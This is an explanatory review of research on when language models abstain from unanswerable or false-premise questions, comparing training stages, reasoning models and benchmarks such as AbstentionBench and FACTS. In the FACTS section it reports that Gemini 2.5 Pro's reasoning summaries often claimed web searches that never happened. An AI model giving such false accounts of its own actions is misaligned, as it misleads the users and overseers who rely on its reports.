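Nobody outside Google can repeat the Gemini test exactly, because Google released neither the hedging prompts nor the version of Gemini Pro that scored 0%. The nearest substitute is a comparison of open models whose developers publish copies from several stages of training. Post-training usually made these models abstain on more unanswerable questions too, but the gains were much smaller than Gemini Pro's and did not extend to every kind of question. Two other open models abstained much less often after training in step-by-step reasoning.

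### Google's Gemma models

Google used the method again within months for Gemma, a family of small open models built with Gemini's methods. The technical report, *Gemma* (2024), describes adding SFT examples that encourage hedging, refusals and closer attribution to a supplied text. Google wrote that, "following Gemini", it found that such examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores.

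The report gives no figures for this, so it is unknown how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the hedging examples. Google published the pretrained and finished versions of both Gemma models (2 and 7 billion parameters), so outsiders can measure the overall effect of post-training. To isolate the effect of the hedging examples, they would also need a version that Google had tuned without those examples.

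### How AbstentionBench tests abstention

The broadest evidence comes from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built from 20 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to test for needless abstention. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. In one example, the model has to work out how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is three meters above the ground, without being given the ladder's length or any other speed.

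Parts of the benchmark match each of Google's two kinds of unanswerable prompt. It has 30 test sets when two of its datasets are split by question type, and four of the 30 contain questions with false premises. One is FalseQA, by Hu and colleagues, whose paper Google's report cites for examples of such questions. The closest matches for questions about a supplied text are SQuAD 2.0, which uses short passages; QASPER, which uses computer science papers; and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. In one SQuAD example, a passage lists events that the University of Chicago holds in January, in May and over the summer, and the user asks what it holds in February.

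FalseQA has some flaws as a test. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used 1,374 FalseQA prompts, half of them unanswerable, and found "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" in both the answerable and unanswerable halves. The paper reworded one copy but still does not treat FalseQA as a clean benchmark.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply abstained. Its instructions counted correcting a false premise as abstention, so "Leopards don't have wings" counted as abstaining in reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time and missed 17% of the replies that people had marked as abstentions. Its prompt stated whether each question called for abstention, which may have biased its verdicts toward the expected result.

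The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had an average abstention recall of 71%. GPT-4o reached 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the generation after Gemini 1.0, reached 67%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

The kind of question mattered far more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model abstained on 95% of questions whose answers had changed since its training, but on only 53% of those with false premises, its lowest score among the benchmark's six categories. Google reported a single score of 69.3%, which could average over similar differences between kinds of question.

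### What each stage of training changed

To see where abstention comes from, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Its developers published a copy of the model after each of three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model when an automatic check confirms that its output is correct, such as the solution to a math problem.

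The table shows abstention recall and accuracy on the answerable questions, both averaged across the benchmark. The last row gives results for the same base models after Meta's own post-training, which used several rounds of SFT and DPO.

| Version | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
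| Tülu 3 after DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

SFT raised recall by 8 points for the larger model but barely changed the smaller one's average. Preference tuning with DPO raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, and RLVR then lowered it by a point or two. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes a model worse at handling uncertain questions, but so small a drop is weak evidence for this, given how often the judge makes mistakes.

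The smaller model's average recall stayed flat after SFT because recall tended to rise for most kinds of question but dropped sharply for questions about a text or problem that lacks a necessary detail, which the benchmark calls "underspecified context". Later stages did not make up the loss, so the finished model abstained on these questions less often than the pretrained one. The 70-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. The researchers think the SFT data may have contained too few prompts of this kind.

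Tülu 3 therefore supports Google's result better for false premises than for questions about a supplied text. The text questions from SQuAD 2.0, QASPER and MuSiQue are all in the category where results got worse. But that category has 12 test sets, including math problems with missing numbers and medical questions with the patient's details removed. The comparison of training stages combines all 12, so results on the text questions may have been better than those for the category as a whole.

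The Tülu developers had also trained their models on part of CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that a model should not simply comply with. Seven of AbstentionBench's 30 test sets come from the same collection, and Kirichenko and colleagues warn that this overlap may affect the scores. Training on CoCoNot makes Tülu 3 a poor test of ordinary post-training, but it also makes the experiment more like Google's, because in both cases developers trained on examples of the behavior they wanted and the model then showed more of it. To match Google's comparison, researchers would need to train Tülu 3 with and without the CoCoNot examples and run the benchmark on both versions.

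On the smaller model, Meta's recipe raised recall by 22 points, while the full Tülu recipe raised it by 7. Both started from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from post-training. Tülu's version was more accurate on answerable questions, at 75% against 70%, so a recipe that makes a model's answers more accurate does not necessarily teach it when not to answer.

Neither pretrained model scored near zero, so Google's 0% is no guide to how a pretrained model would score. The 44% and 49% may also be unreliable, because a pretrained model often continues a question without answering it, and the researchers checked their judge only on replies from two post-trained models. If the judge mistook some of these continuations for abstention, the true gain from post-training was larger than the table shows.

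Abstention precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so the models with high recall were not hedging on everything. Google's test could not rule out that possibility for Gemini Pro. In one exception from the Tülu comparison, post-training made the 8-billion-parameter model abstain too often on answerable questions about recent events.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, its starting point. The other, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as 24%.

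On the ladder problem, s1.1's reasoning included the fact that the ladder's length was missing. The model then tried several lengths, found none that led clearly to one of the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 meters per second. The researchers found that both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention either failed to improve or got worse.

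Two models are too few to show that reasoning always has this effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 66%, just below GPT-4o, but scored higher on two of the false-premise sets. A system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) can also restore some of the lost abstention. When the researchers used one to tell the models to question incorrect assumptions and not to guess, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more, with little loss of precision.

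The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by researchers in Beijing, also found mixed results in a small test of obscure facts. It put 39 questions, all of which have answers, to each model four times. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.7% of them with reasoning switched on and 7.7% with it off, a difference of about three questions. GPT-5 mini did the opposite, declining 32.7% at its low reasoning setting and 9.0% at its high one. Its wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%, while its right answers rose only from 60.3% to 64.7%, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

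### What happened to later Gemini models?

Later Gemini models rarely decline to answer on the closed-book part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard, where models answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 1.4% of the questions and got 76.4% right. The last column of the table shows how often each model declined when it did not answer correctly.

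| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong or unclear | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models because it answered the most questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 4 Sonnet answered far fewer questions correctly but declined more than half of those it didn't get right.

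The 2023 test used unanswerable questions, but every FACTS question has an answer, so the low rate for Gemini 3 Pro is not a failed replication. A model could always point out that tigers don't lay eggs and still guess when a FACTS question asks for the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract. The FACTS questions are also unusually hard, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five open models all answered wrongly. FACTS separately tests answers based on a supplied document, but the document always contains what the user asks for.

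Gemini models declined to answer more often on a different set of FACTS questions, where they could search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 12.6% of these questions, and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%. The two sets differ too much to show whether the search tool caused the higher rates.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* found the same tendency to answer from memory rather than decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted every question in all four runs and got 18.6% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers ran only once, got 35 right and 4 wrong and declined none. With so few questions, a model that declines up to about 7% of the time could still decline none. About 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summaries included a claim to have searched the web, although the researchers had not given it a search tool.

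Anthropic's newer models also show a tradeoff between abstaining and answering more closed-book questions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which accounts for wrong answers, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

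### False premises in 2026

Anthropic has published results that are closer to Google's hedging test. Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time, according to the news story *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 Has a 92% Honesty Rate, Fewer Hallucinations* (2026). *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers measures of honesty that include resistance to false premises. Mythos Preview did better than the other tested Claude models on nearly all of them.

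Opus 4.7 did better on two tests of input hallucination than on false premises. Input hallucination is when a model invents something about the material it was given. Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on these tests, and Claude Mythos scored 84.8% and 93.8%. The tests roughly match Google's questions about a text that lacks the answer. False premises were also harder for the small Llama model on AbstentionBench.

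These scores don't show that a Claude model hedges better than Gemini Pro did in 2023, because the prompts and scoring differ. They also don't show how much post-training contributed, because they describe only finished models. The false-premise score does show that such questions still often caused errors in the spring of 2026, when Opus 4.7 missed the false premise in more than one in five of them.

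Small models vary much more. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's device with 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that does not exist. The model abstained or corrected the premise on 30.9% of them and invented an answer to the other 69.1%. A Gemma model invented answers to about 26% and a Llama model to about 13%. The on-device model wrongly declined only one of 150 ordinary questions, so it erred heavily towards answering. The models are similar in size, so the gaps between them suggest that training matters more than size here.

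Most of these tests use questions written to contain a false premise, and users' own mistakes can be harder to spot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The paper tested whether five models were less confident on 500 questions with a false premise than on 500 without. It measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false-premise question gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the models' raw confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58.

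Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound raised the score somewhat, to between 0.64 and 0.67 for four of the five. Even then, the models mostly endorsed the false premises. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84. On SelfAware, an older benchmark, scores of 0.97 to 0.99 showed that answerable and unanswerable questions were almost perfectly separable, but the two kinds also differ in topic and vocabulary. A model can learn to react to those differences without checking the premise.

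*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. A user who states a false claim confidently is therefore less likely to be corrected than one who sounds unsure about the same claim.
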